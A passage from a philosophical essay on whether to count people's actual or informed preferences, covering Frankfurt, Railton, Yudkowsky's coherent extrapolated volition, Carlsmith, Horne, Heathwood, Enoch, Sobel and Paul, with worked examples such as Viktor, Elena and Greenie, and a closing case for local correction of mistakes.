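The best-known account of higher-order desires is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) give the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

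Frankfurt illustrated this with two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take it to prevail. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire prevails. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain that, for Frankfurt, neither addict's will is free, because the unwilling addict's will is not the one she wants to have and there is no will that the wanton wants to have.

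Frankfurt was writing about freedom, but his account extends easily to the question of which preferences other people should count. Someone who helps the unwilling addict resist the drug is acting on her own preference about which of her desires should win. The wanton has no such higher-order preference, so higher-order idealisation gives no reason to correct him, even if he takes the drug only because he wrongly thinks it harmless. This gap in the approach may extend to young children, though most adults have at least a general wish not to act on mistakes.

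It is less obvious why the higher-order desire should prevail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a woman who sadistically wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Both desires are hers, so he asks why the one about the other should take priority. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, add that people can't always disown what they disapprove of. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to affect what she does, yet that desire may still be a central part of who she is.

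The philosopher Gary Watson thought that a higher-order desire takes priority only when it reflects the person's judgement about what is worth doing. The woman who wishes she weren't sadistic presumably thinks that cruelty is bad and doesn't think that her colleague's failure would be good. If her wish came only from a fear of looking unpleasant, there would be less reason to let it override her other desires. So on Watson's account, an observer has to know why a person has a higher-order preference before relying on it.

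### What an informed adviser would recommend

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposed a different way of using preferences about preferences. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage from his 1986 article "Moral Realism". Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information about his own mind, body, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This improved version of A is called A+. To find out what is good for A, we ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual situation, rather than what he wants for himself.

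Suppose A is crossing a marsh in fog and wants to press straight on. A+ knows where all the firm ground is, so if he were crossing, he would take a short cut over the marsh and save an hour. But he would want A to go back to the road and to want a map, though A+ needs neither himself. A can't tell firm ground from bog, so A would drown if a rescuer gave him what A+ wants for himself.

Philosophers call the mistake behind such a rescue the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a thing in terms of what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. Here we want to know what is good for a man who doesn't know the marsh, but giving him complete knowledge of the marsh changes what is good for him.

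The drug case has the same problem. A fully informed version of the patient would know the right dose and every interaction, so she would be happy with just the number and would find the advice to ask a pharmacist tedious. But for her actual self, who may start a third medicine next month, she would choose the answer with the warning. "What the patient would prefer if informed" could mean either preference, and only the second, which is Railton's version, suits somebody who will remain uninformed. It also suits the Danes who are too frightened to give blood, since their informed selves might still want them to stay at home if nothing could calm them.

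A later objection to Railton is that A may have no rational way to acquire the desire that A+ recommends. A+ may know that A would love being a beekeeper, but if A has no evidence of this, it may be irrational for him to want to keep bees, and A+ could hardly want him to be irrational. What A+ could convey to A therefore limits what he can sensibly recommend. This makes the ideal adviser more like a real one, who has to give reasons that the other person can follow.

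Railton's adviser, A's idealised self, has preferences about A's preferences, but A has no say in how he is idealised. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, a 2025 paper in the journal Organon F, describes Railton as tying non-moral value to natural facts that are independent of subjective opinions. On this account, A could reject the procedure and its verdict would still hold for him. Carlsmith considers someone who cares little for the truth and deliberately shuts off inquiry to protect a comforting belief. Railton would give this person's ideal self all the facts regardless. If the person's own higher-order preferences guided the idealisation, the wish not to know would at least have to count.

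This is part of a wider dispute between critics of idealisation, such as Enoch, and subjectivists, who hold that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealisation both overlook that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. Idealising usually means asking what people would desire with full information or full experience. Dorsey argues that the central idea of subjectivism does require idealising people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. If he is right, the need to idealise doesn't support using full information as the standard, and objections to that standard don't automatically apply to idealising in general.

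Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, distinguishes two roles that information can play. In the negative role, it cancels a desire, as when Williams's man learns that the bottle holds petrol. In the positive role, it creates one, as when a person who has never heard of kiwi fruit tries one and loves it. People who want others to correct their mistakes have plainly asked for the first kind of help, but they may not have asked anyone to act on the thousands of desires they would acquire if they knew about everything there is to enjoy.

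### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave people's wishes about idealisation a formal place in the procedure. He was asking what goal to give a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition".

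Extrapolating Fred's volition here is a local correction that changes one belief. Yudkowsky then extended the idea so that the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would also have to extrapolate their wishes in the way they wish it to, so it would determine whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before working out what the resulting volition favours.

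Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and that somebody has to stop him, but an AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he just hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that no such beings exist, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

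Fred's higher-order wish is partly uninformed because it is attached to a false belief about celestial beings. Yudkowsky checks that Fred would still have the wish without that belief, so he is already correcting the wish he uses to correct Fred.

He proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once. He might need years of education to accept another conclusion, and a third might be incomprehensible to him.
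- Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for instance because it depends on decisions the person has not yet made.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not.

Spread, muddle and distance should each weaken a recommendation to do something more than they weaken a warning against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anybody from destroying all of it. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

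He set a stricter limit for human beings. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such extrapolation and too fond of interfering in others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him.

"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, weighing how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a major problem is that human values may not converge. The entry also says that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for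 an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

Before the AI can correct Fred's preferences, it needs a procedure for finding out how he wants it to extrapolate his wishes. A programmer has to choose this first procedure, because it can't come from Fred's extrapolated wishes before anyone has extrapolated them. Yudkowsky describes the procedure only as "something complicated", and his proposal works only if the result doesn't depend much on the programmer's choice.

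### When the higher-order preference is mistaken

Fred's belief in celestial beings did no harm, but a mistaken higher-order preference can make matters worse. Viktor takes heart tablets and prefers to treat his low mood with a herbal remedy, not knowing that it stops the tablets from working properly. He wants his preferences about medicine to follow his cousin's advice, because he thinks she is a pharmacist. She sells cosmetics in a pharmacy. The trouble then unfolds in stages:

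1. Viktor's preference for the remedy rests on ignorance, so it is a candidate for correction. His own standard is to ask his cousin. She likes the remedy, and his preference stands.
2. His wish to follow his cousin also rests on a mistake, and he would drop it if he knew what her job was. Whatever made the first preference suspect makes this one suspect too.
3. Correcting the wish requires another standard. If an observer supplies it, Viktor's own standards are no longer deciding. If Viktor supplies it, it is a further preference, about how to decide whom to trust.
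4. That further preference may also rest on a mistake, and so on without end.

The regress is less serious in Viktor's case than it looks. He wants his cousin's advice because he wants sound advice, just as Williams's man wanted the contents of the bottle because he wanted gin. Telling him about her job helps him get what he wanted. Many higher-order preferences are instrumental in this way, and a local correction deals with them. The regress is serious when a person holds the higher-order preference for its own sake. For example, someone might want their preferences to follow their family's traditions whether or not the family is well informed.

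The simplest way to stop the regress is to accept people's actual higher-order preferences. Frankfurt came close to this, requiring only that people be satisfied with a higher-order desire, meaning that they have no still higher desire to be rid of it. One advantage is that an observer can learn people's higher-order preferences by asking them. But Viktor is satisfied with his wish to follow his cousin, so this approach leaves him with the remedy. Carlsmith objects that the approach makes people infallible about the standards by which they judge everything else. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that many philosophers also think a desire can be unopposed and still be arbitrary. They discuss Michael Bratman's suggestion that what matters is a settled policy of treating a desire as a reason to act, but they suspect that such a policy would carry little authority if the person believed the desire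 gave no reason.

A more demanding stopping point is a set of preferences that meets its own standards. To test for this, we apply a procedure to a person and check whether the resulting person would choose the same procedure. The table shows how this might go for Viktor.

| What shapes Viktor's views on medicine | Whose advice he then wants to follow |
|---|---|
| His cousin | His cousin's |
| A qualified pharmacist | The pharmacist's |
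| A sect that condemns all medicine | The sect's |
| The toss of a coin | The pharmacist's |

Only the coin fails the test, because Viktor would not choose to keep tossing it. The sect and the pharmacist pass equally well. Carlsmith makes the general point that anyone able to brainwash a person into valuing only paperclips could probably also make that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. So the test rules out some procedures but gives no way to choose among the rest.

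The remaining option is to ask how well a higher-order preference coheres with the person's other attitudes, including ordinary ones. Viktor checks his electrician's qualifications, was furious when a man without a licence sold him insurance, and wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up. Trusting his cousin whatever her training fits badly with these attitudes, and joining the sect would fit even worse. Coherence also allows criticism in both directions, so if someone's favourite way of forming preferences would require giving up something they love, they can reject either the method or their preference for that thing.

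Coherence has its own problems. Somebody has to decide which attitudes to include and whether to weigh them by number, strength or how long the person has held them. Sayre-McCord and Smith's work suggests weighing them by stability, since they hold that the beliefs and desires most truly a person's own are those that would persist through new experience and reflection. But they also describe a mother who is sure that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and would explain away any evidence against it. Her belief is very stable but may be wrong. Stability helps to identify what is characteristic of a person, as Sayre-McCord and Smith intended, but it is a poor guide to what needs correcting.

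Of these stopping points, coherence handles Viktor's case best. It explains why his trust in his cousin is a mistake by his own standards, which we can't do if we accept his actual preferences. It also gives a reason to prefer the pharmacist to the sect, unlike the self-endorsement test. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer.

### Two endorsed procedures and opposite verdicts

Elena enjoys eating pork and knows little about how pigs die. She has two firm preferences about how she makes decisions. She wants to face what her choices involve, and she doesn't want to make lasting decisions while she is upset.

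Suppose Elena can learn about a slaughterhouse in two ways. If she visits it, she comes away preferring, with strength 3, to give up pork. If she instead reads a full written account of it and waits a week, she prefers, with strength 2, to go on eating pork. Suppose also that the visit and the account contain exactly the same facts, and that she makes no error of reasoning either way. Elena then has two conflicting informed preferences, and Hare's rule that we should count the informed preference doesn't settle which one to count.

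Averaging them doesn't resolve the difficulty, because no fact about pigs determines how much weight each should get. If v is the weight given to the calm reading, her combined preference for pork is 2v − 3(1 − v), or 5v − 3. Pork wins if v is above 0.6 and loses if it is below.

Her actual higher-order preferences don't determine which procedure to use either, because she endorses both. Each procedure would also lead her to reject the other. After the visit she would regard the week of calm reading as a way of avoiding the truth, and after the reading she would regard the visit as a shock that proves nothing. Coherence with her judgements about past experiences could favour one procedure, but those judgements conflict. She is glad that photographs of a famine once moved her to give money, which suggests that she trusts what vivid experience does to her. But she also refused to fly for years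 after watching film of a plane crash, and she now thinks this was foolish.

An observer can tell Elena how the visit and the reading would each affect her. But if the observer discounts her liking for pork on the grounds that she would lose it if informed, that depends on choosing between procedures, which Elena has not done.

### Choices that no procedure makes for us

Carlsmith argues that Elena's difficulty is widespread. He criticises the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. Defenders of this view have to say which way of idealising is right, and he considers three possible sources for the answer.

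The first is full information about the world, which seems the obvious choice because someone who has it is missing nothing. But if facts alone can't determine what people should want for its own sake, as Hume held, then more facts won't resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sakes. The order in which someone learns the facts may also affect what they end up wanting. Carlsmith asks an altruist to imagine a novel, containing no falsehoods or logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. The altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. A being with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who longs to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't explain to the original. The original would rather have happy puppies,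 and it's hard to say that he is making a mistake.

The next option is to let the person's actual attitudes choose the idealisation procedure, but Carlsmith finds them too conflicted to select one. People might set up their own idealisation differently depending on the weather or what they had for breakfast. The remaining option is to use the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, but this brings back the regress. However many copies of himself Carlsmith imagines checking each step of his reasoning, he can always imagine more copies checking those.

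Carlsmith concludes that people have to make some of these choices themselves, and that in doing so they partly create their values rather than just discovering them. Imaginary versions of oneself can advise, but a person is free to reject their advice. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure led to it.

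Carlsmith partly supplies the best reply himself. Many concepts are useful despite having vague boundaries, and a person's possible ideal selves may agree about a great deal. None of Carlsmith's plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him whatever else they disagree about. He also accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value. In discussion with readers, he agreed that it is reasonable to defer to a version of oneself reached by small steps, if the self at each step endorses the next.

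This reply works well for most of the preferences discussed here. Viktor and the man with the petrol are mistaken about how to get what they want, and any procedure they could take seriously would correct them. The reply helps little with Elena's case, which depends on whether revulsion is a way of understanding a fact or a distraction from it. Small steps could lead her to either view. Carlsmith's own position also leaves it unclear what separates a considered choice of values from an arbitrary one if a person may reject any ideal self. He is moderately optimistic about finding an answer but does not claim to have one.

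### Ideal selves who disagree

Horne raises a similar problem by asking how many ideal selves a person has. In Horne's example, a woman called Greenie wants health, enriching experiences and close relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she could become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker specialising in green technology. She could also become a violent eco-terrorist who finds the life meaningful and the company excellent. Each of these is a version of Greenie without errors. Either she has one ideal self, who finds all the lives equally attractive and can't choose between them, or she has several who disagree, some of whom find the others repulsive.

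Horne objects to favouring the ideal self closest to Greenie as she is now, because closeness is hard to measure and several ideal selves may be equally close. Resemblance to our present outlook is also a doubtful reason to favour an ideal self, since we idealise because that outlook contains mistakes.

The ideal selves could also vote. Horne thinks some voting rule could probably handle the technical problems, but the choice of rule matters. Suppose Greenie has seven ideal selves, who rank three careers as follows.

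| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Banker | Conservationist | Biologist |
| 2 | Biologist | Conservationist | Banker |
| 2 | Conservationist | Biologist | Banker |

If the career with the most first choices wins, Greenie should be a banker, even though four of the seven put banking last. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, the conservationist wins with 9 points against 6 for each of the others. Horne's main objection to voting is that it would cut people off from their own reasons. Hardly anyone could work out the result, and a person who did learn it might sensibly not feel inclined to act on it.

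Horne's own solution is to let the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. Greenie should follow the advice of the ideal self she would choose to become if she could survey them all. Horne compares the chosen self to a trustee, who acts in somebody's interests without taking orders from them. People already make similar choices when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike who they would become.

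Another reply reduces the number of ideal selves. Horne's procedure allows idealisation to add new desires and drop old ones, which is how one of Greenie's ideal selves can be an eco-terrorist. Correcting only her false beliefs, and leaving her other attitudes alone, would produce fewer ideal selves. They might still disagree about her career, but they would agree that she shouldn't drink petrol. Disagreement among ideal selves is therefore a stronger objection to planning a person's whole life from their informed preferences than to correcting a single error about a medicine.

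One objection to Horne's solution is that it gives the final say to the same poorly informed person whose mistakes made idealisation necessary. Horne answers that by this stage idealisation has already removed the options that depend on error, so Greenie's choice among the rest is properly up to her. This answer works only if she can see each ideal self as it really is, which Horne admits is impossible. A real person would have to choose based on a rough and perhaps mistaken impression of each one.

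## The case for counting preferences as they are

If we counted the preferences Greenie actually has, we wouldn't need to choose among her ideal selves. A minority of philosophers recommend this. They defend the simplest version of the desire theory of well-being, which Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes as the view that it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observed that defenders of desire theories seemed to have agreed to count the desires people would have in some hypothetical situation, and wanted to return to counting their actual desires.

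The main arguments against idealisation are that correcting preferences is unnecessary, that there is no good reason to do it, and that it has no definite result.

### Whether the mistakes need correcting

In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) tries to reconcile the simple theory with the fact that people sometimes want what is bad for them. He imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted.

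One answer is that the thirsty man wants the river water only as a means to quenching his thirst, and desire theorists do not count desires for means. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2010) tests this by imagining that a restaurant beside the river offers him a free glass of iced water. If he would take it without regret, he never wanted to drink from the river for its own sake. The blogger concludes that nobody has an ill-informed desire for an end, but one example cannot establish such a general claim.

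Another answer works even if the desire does count. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) reports Heathwood's point that satisfying an ill-informed desire may frustrate other, stronger ones. Suppose the man's wish to drink has strength 3 and his wish not to spend the night vomiting will have strength 8. Drinking then does him 3 units of good and 8 of harm, so the theory gives the right verdict without altering any of his desires. Hare's requirement of prudence gave similar verdicts by excluding the present wish, whereas Heathwood counts that wish and lets the others outweigh it.

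Murphy rejects two reasons for preferring informed desires. The first is that people have some desires because of false beliefs, and the second is that they lack other desires because they don't have the relevant true beliefs. He thinks the simple theory has a principled way of dealing with desires that rest on false beliefs.

None of this supports taking the rater's choice about the drug dose at face value. The rater's preference for the confident answer is instrumental, so it has no weight of its own if only intrinsic preferences count. A developer who feeds every recorded choice into a reward model is therefore not "counting preferences as they are" in the sense these philosophers mean. To do that, the developer would have to know what each rater wanted for its own sake, which the recorded choice does not show.

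An option that somebody has never experienced is a harder test for the simple theory. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it but has no desire for it now. His lack of desire doesn't show that pineapple would do him no good. Counting only intrinsic preferences doesn't solve the problem, because this excludes instrumental desires but can't add the desire he lacks.

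A defender of actual preferences could say that someone who has never tried pineapple already wants to eat things that taste good, and that pineapple is a means to this. Sobel attributes a view like this to the philosopher Donald Hubin, who relies on people's actual intrinsic desires and treats their disappointment as a sign that they never had an intrinsic desire for the thing they got. This explanation is natural for food but strained for a friendship or a religious life that somebody has never known. If we say that the person wanted "something worthwhile" all along, we turn nearly everything they care about into a means to one very vague end.

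A better defence is to compare whole outcomes. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) argues that the best outcome for a person need not be the one they now prefer. A desire theorist can say that it is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Suppose Sobel is slightly put off by the look of pineapple, with strength 1, but would want to go on eating it with strength 4 once he had started. The outcome in which he eats it scores 4 − 1 = +3. This calculation uses no hypothetical preference, because he will really have the later desire if he eats the pineapple.

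But this way of counting can imply that people benefit from acquiring pointless desires. Heathwood quotes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with a powerful desire for another injection, and you always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If each morning's desire has strength 5, the addiction adds 1,825 units of satisfied desire in a year. Parfit thought it implausible that this would benefit you.

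Heathwood's own solution is to count only what genuinely attracts a person. Someone can also want a thing in a merely behavioural sense, by being disposed to try to get it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. He may want to turn on radios, but only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood still counts people's actual attractions rather than idealised ones.

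Heathwood applies this to a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. The smoker got what he wanted most, which was not to smoke, but he gained nothing from it. A defender of informed preferences can say that he might not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead excludes the wish because abstaining never attracted the man. The two explanations agree on this case but differ over a buyer enchanted by a fake Rembrandt, who is genuinely attracted to the painting but mistaken about what it is.

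Heathwood has also come to doubt the restriction to intrinsic desires. A father badly wants to see straight A's on his son's report card, perhaps only because of what good grades lead to. Getting his wish seems good for him. If so, satisfying some instrumental desires benefits people, and we can't dismiss the thirsty man's desire just because it was instrumental, though we can still say that his other desires outweigh it.

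In another of Heathwood's cases, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza. One claims to be full, lets the other have it, and would make the same choice again. He knows every relevant fact and still prefers the outcome that is worse for him, because he thinks giving up the slice is the selfless thing to do. So neither actual nor informed preferences are a perfect measure of a person's own good.

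The argument that correction is unnecessary works for the river, Williams's petrol and the drug dose, where people are wrong only about how to get what they want. But it doesn't remove the need for information. To decide whether Sobel should try the pineapple, a defender of actual preferences has to predict what he will want once he has tasted it, which is almost the same prediction a defender of informed preferences has to make.

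### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify correcting preferences. He starts with someone who tells the time by a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the watch may show the wrong time. But if the watch determined what time it was, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument in detail before replying to it.

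Subjectivists hold that desires make things good for people. Enoch argues that if this is so, desires are like a watch that determines what time it is, and there is no point in correcting them. If there is a point in correcting them, that suggests they are more like an ordinary watch, which can be wrong about something independent of it. Subjectivists can count actual desires, which fits their theory but gives hopeless results, since people want terrible things by mistake. They can instead count informed desires, which gives better results, but they can't explain why those desires should count without giving up subjectivism.

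Enoch meant his argument to undermine subjectivism, not to support counting preferences as they are. Anyone who uses it to support counting them that way must deny that doing so gives hopeless results, and so needs a defence like Heathwood's.

Enoch considered four reasons that an idealiser might give:

- Better information makes desires more accurate. He replies that this is the reason for charging a watch battery, and it assumes an independent fact for desires to be accurate about.
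- Informed desires give the right verdicts. He grants this for the sake of argument, but many theories could be built to give the right verdicts, so a theory needs some further attraction.
- People already idealise in everyday life. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and the philosopher David Lewis offered this habit as a reason to idealise. Enoch thinks the habit reveals a common belief, true or false, that value is independent of us and that careful imagining helps us detect it.
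- Everyday thinking about value is confused, and a theory of informed desires would keep most of what is useful in it and drop the rest. Enoch admits that his objections do not damage this revisionary answer.

Because of this last admission, Enoch's official conclusion does not apply to many of the people he was criticising. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all intended their theories to be revisionary.

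Sobel also doubts that idealisers chose their theory just to get the answers they wanted. Critics of full information often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want. Someone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose a standard whose results are so hard to discover.

His main reply is a reason for idealising that Enoch had not considered. Suppose we want to know which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. We might have them cleanse their palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. We could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody knows which flavour is supposed to win. We can take these precautions to ensure that the person tastes each ice cream as it really is, without assuming any independent fact about which one they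 ought to prefer.

Sobel thinks information does the same for desires in general. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. In Sobel's view, a desire that would not survive accurate information is not really for its object as it actually is. The example involves independent facts, as Enoch's watch analogy requires, but they are about what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good.

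This is a good answer when a person is wrong about what an option is like, as the rater is in thinking the confident answer is safe. It is less convincing when information changes a desire without revealing more about the option. The film of a plane crash that kept Elena from flying for years was accurate, but it didn't give her a more accurate idea of an ordinary flight. Sobel needs a way to separate information that shows what an option is like from information that only changes what we want, which is hard when the material is frightening or moving.

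Enoch also argued that subjectivists should count actual desires unless they have a special reason not to. A main attraction of subjectivism is that it ties people's good to what they care about, so nobody has to accept that something they don't care about is good for them. Enoch thought that only actual desires could provide this connection. Sobel replied that people don't feel alienated from a good thing just because they hadn't heard of it. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. It would be odd to refuse such advice because the resulting desire would not be one's own. Enoch's default would also give authority to desires that people disown, which would do little to prevent alienation.

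Enoch responded in a further paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, whose title makes it clear that he was not persuaded.

His argument also causes trouble for the other critics of idealisation. When he discussed Hubin's restriction to intrinsic desires, he asked why some desires should count and not others, and called this challenge "exactly analogous" to the one he puts to idealisers. The same question applies to anyone who sets aside the thirsty man's desire because it is instrumental. So the first two arguments don't combine easily. If every restriction needs a special justification, the simple theory can no longer just leave out desires based on mistakes about means. It has to count them all and rely on other desires to outweigh them.

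Enoch's dilemma has little force in the drug case. Whether the dose is safe does not depend on what the rater prefers, so the rating can be wrong, like an ordinary watch, and there is good reason to check it. The dilemma matters more when a rater says which of two accurate answers is more pleasant to read. The rater's preference nearly determines which one is more pleasant, so a developer who "improves" that preference will have a harder time explaining what was wrong with it.

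### Learning what every life is like

Some of the best-known objections to full information came from David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel, who took the approach seriously and published their criticisms between 1988 and 1995. Their common complaint, as Sobel later described it, was that they did not see how anybody could have a perfect forecast of all the lives open to one person.

Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare every first kiss you might have had, you would need to know what each would be like for you. But after one of them you would have kissed someone, so you could not experience the next as a first. Better memory or greater intelligence would not solve this, because some experiences depend on not having had others, and a person who has been through everything has lost that ignorance.

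When a person samples several possible lives, the memory of each one colours those sampled after it. Erasing each experience before the next begins would prevent this, but then nobody would remember all the lives and be able to compare them. Five lives can be sampled in 120 different orders, and the person's final preference might depend on the order. The ice cream test got round this by having people cleanse their palates and by varying the order, but there is no similar way to clear away the effects of a life in a monastery before sampling a life at sea.

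Elena's case showed that how someone learns the facts can matter too. A full-information standard requires giving her all the facts but doesn't specify how to present them.

A fully informed version of a person may also not speak for that person. Fumagalli quotes Rosati, who doubts that people would recognise this version's judgements as authoritative, and Loeb, who doubts that the motives of someone so different could be relevant to a person's good. Both doubts would remain even if only one ideal self were possible, so they don't depend on ideal selves disagreeing.

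Sobel's answer to Enoch is vulnerable to his own earlier argument. He defended idealisation because it promises an accurate picture of each option, and he accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide one. But he had earlier argued that full information can't provide an accurate picture of whole lives. He still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being, but he doesn't claim to have answered every objection to them.

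### Experiences that teach or change a person

The philosopher L. A. Paul found a related problem in everyday choices. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the two main definitions from Paul's book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of a new fruit. It is personally transformative if it substantially revises a person's core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways.

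Friedman reconstructs the argument about the epistemic kind roughly as follows:

1. A choice is rational only if the person's preferences among the possible outcomes are informed.
2. People normally inform these preferences by imagining what each outcome would be like for them.
3. If an outcome includes a wholly new kind of experience, they can't imagine it well enough.
4. They could rely on other people's testimony or on moral considerations instead, but the choice would then be inauthentic and would alienate them from their own future.
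5. So nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

If this is right, the question of what an uninformed person would prefer if informed often has no useful answer before the event, because the person can't work it out by thinking and an observer can't tell them.

Friedman partly accepts the demand for informed preferences. If a shop introduces two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and a customer prefers one with no idea what is in either, something is wrong with that preference. But she doesn't think a person needs to know exactly how an experience will feel. Hardly anyone has been mauled by a shark, and we can all rationally prefer not to be. A particular person might conceivably find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. Prospective parents likewise know a great deal about what having children involves, including much about how it feels,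 and they have other things to consider, such as whether they can afford it.

She is also unconvinced that relying on other sources is inauthentic. Someone who has a child because they have wanted one for as long as they can remember seems to be acting on a preference of their own. Standard decision theory doesn't cause the problem either. It is a theory of how to act on the preferences and degrees of belief people have, provided these are coherent, and it doesn't require the preferences to be informed.

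Friedman's reply is persuasive for epistemic transformations, the only kind she discusses. Partial information is often enough to tell which way a preference would go, even if not exactly how strong it would be.

Personal transformation is harder to deal with. Suppose a woman prefers, with strength 2, not to have a child, but would be glad, with strength 7, to have the child if she had one. Her preference would shift by 9. Part of the shift would come from learning what being a parent is like, and part from becoming a different sort of person. Only the first part looks like correcting ignorance. No experiment could give her the knowledge without the change, so nobody can say how much of the shift, if any, reflects her present ignorance.

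### What local correction avoids

These objections are mostly to requiring full information, which is rarely needed to correct a mistake. Sobel notes that Williams required only that people be free of false beliefs, and that Lewis required perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition. Local correction requires even less than either of these.

Telling the man who wants gin that his bottle contains petrol doesn't require him to survey the lives open to him, and because he has only one fact to learn, the order of learning doesn't matter. He will put the glass down whether he reads the label, smells the petrol or takes a friend's word for it. He is also the same man afterwards, and will be glad that somebody told him. The reason for correcting him comes from his own wish for gin, so we don't need an independent standard of value to see that he has made a mistake.

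Sobel considers a more charitable version of Enoch's argument, in which Enoch would accept information about the means to a person's ends and reject only information that changes the ends. Sobel thinks Enoch's reply to Hubin rules this version out. But this version is more plausible, and it still allows local correction of means.

Local correction can leave a person worse off when it fixes only one of two mistakes that cancel out. For example, a woman deciding whether to take a course of tablets might overestimate both how much good and how much harm they will do.

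| Her beliefs | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Preference for the tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Corrected about the harm only | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Corrected about both | 3 | 5 | −2 |

A patient who gets no advice refuses the tablets, as she would if she knew everything relevant. If a doctor corrects only her beliefs about the side effects, she takes them. The remedy is to check the other beliefs her choice depends on. This is more work than correcting one belief but far less than describing every life she might lead.

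Local correction also leaves part of the problem that preferences can depend on how people learn the facts. Elena's does, even though her question concerns a single practice and the relevant facts would fit on a page. Missing experience is a problem only for some choices. People who are unsure about pineapple can taste it, but they can't try having a child before they decide.

A practical check is to ask whether the preference would change in the same direction under several reasonable ways of presenting the missing fact. If it would, as with the petrol and the drug interaction, it makes little difference which version of the informed preference we use. But if whether or how it changes depends on the presentation, no single informed preference can replace the actual one, and the case for counting the actual one is stronger. Counting preferences as they are is then a sensible fallback, even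 for someone who rejects it as a general rule.

### A defence of moderately informed preferences

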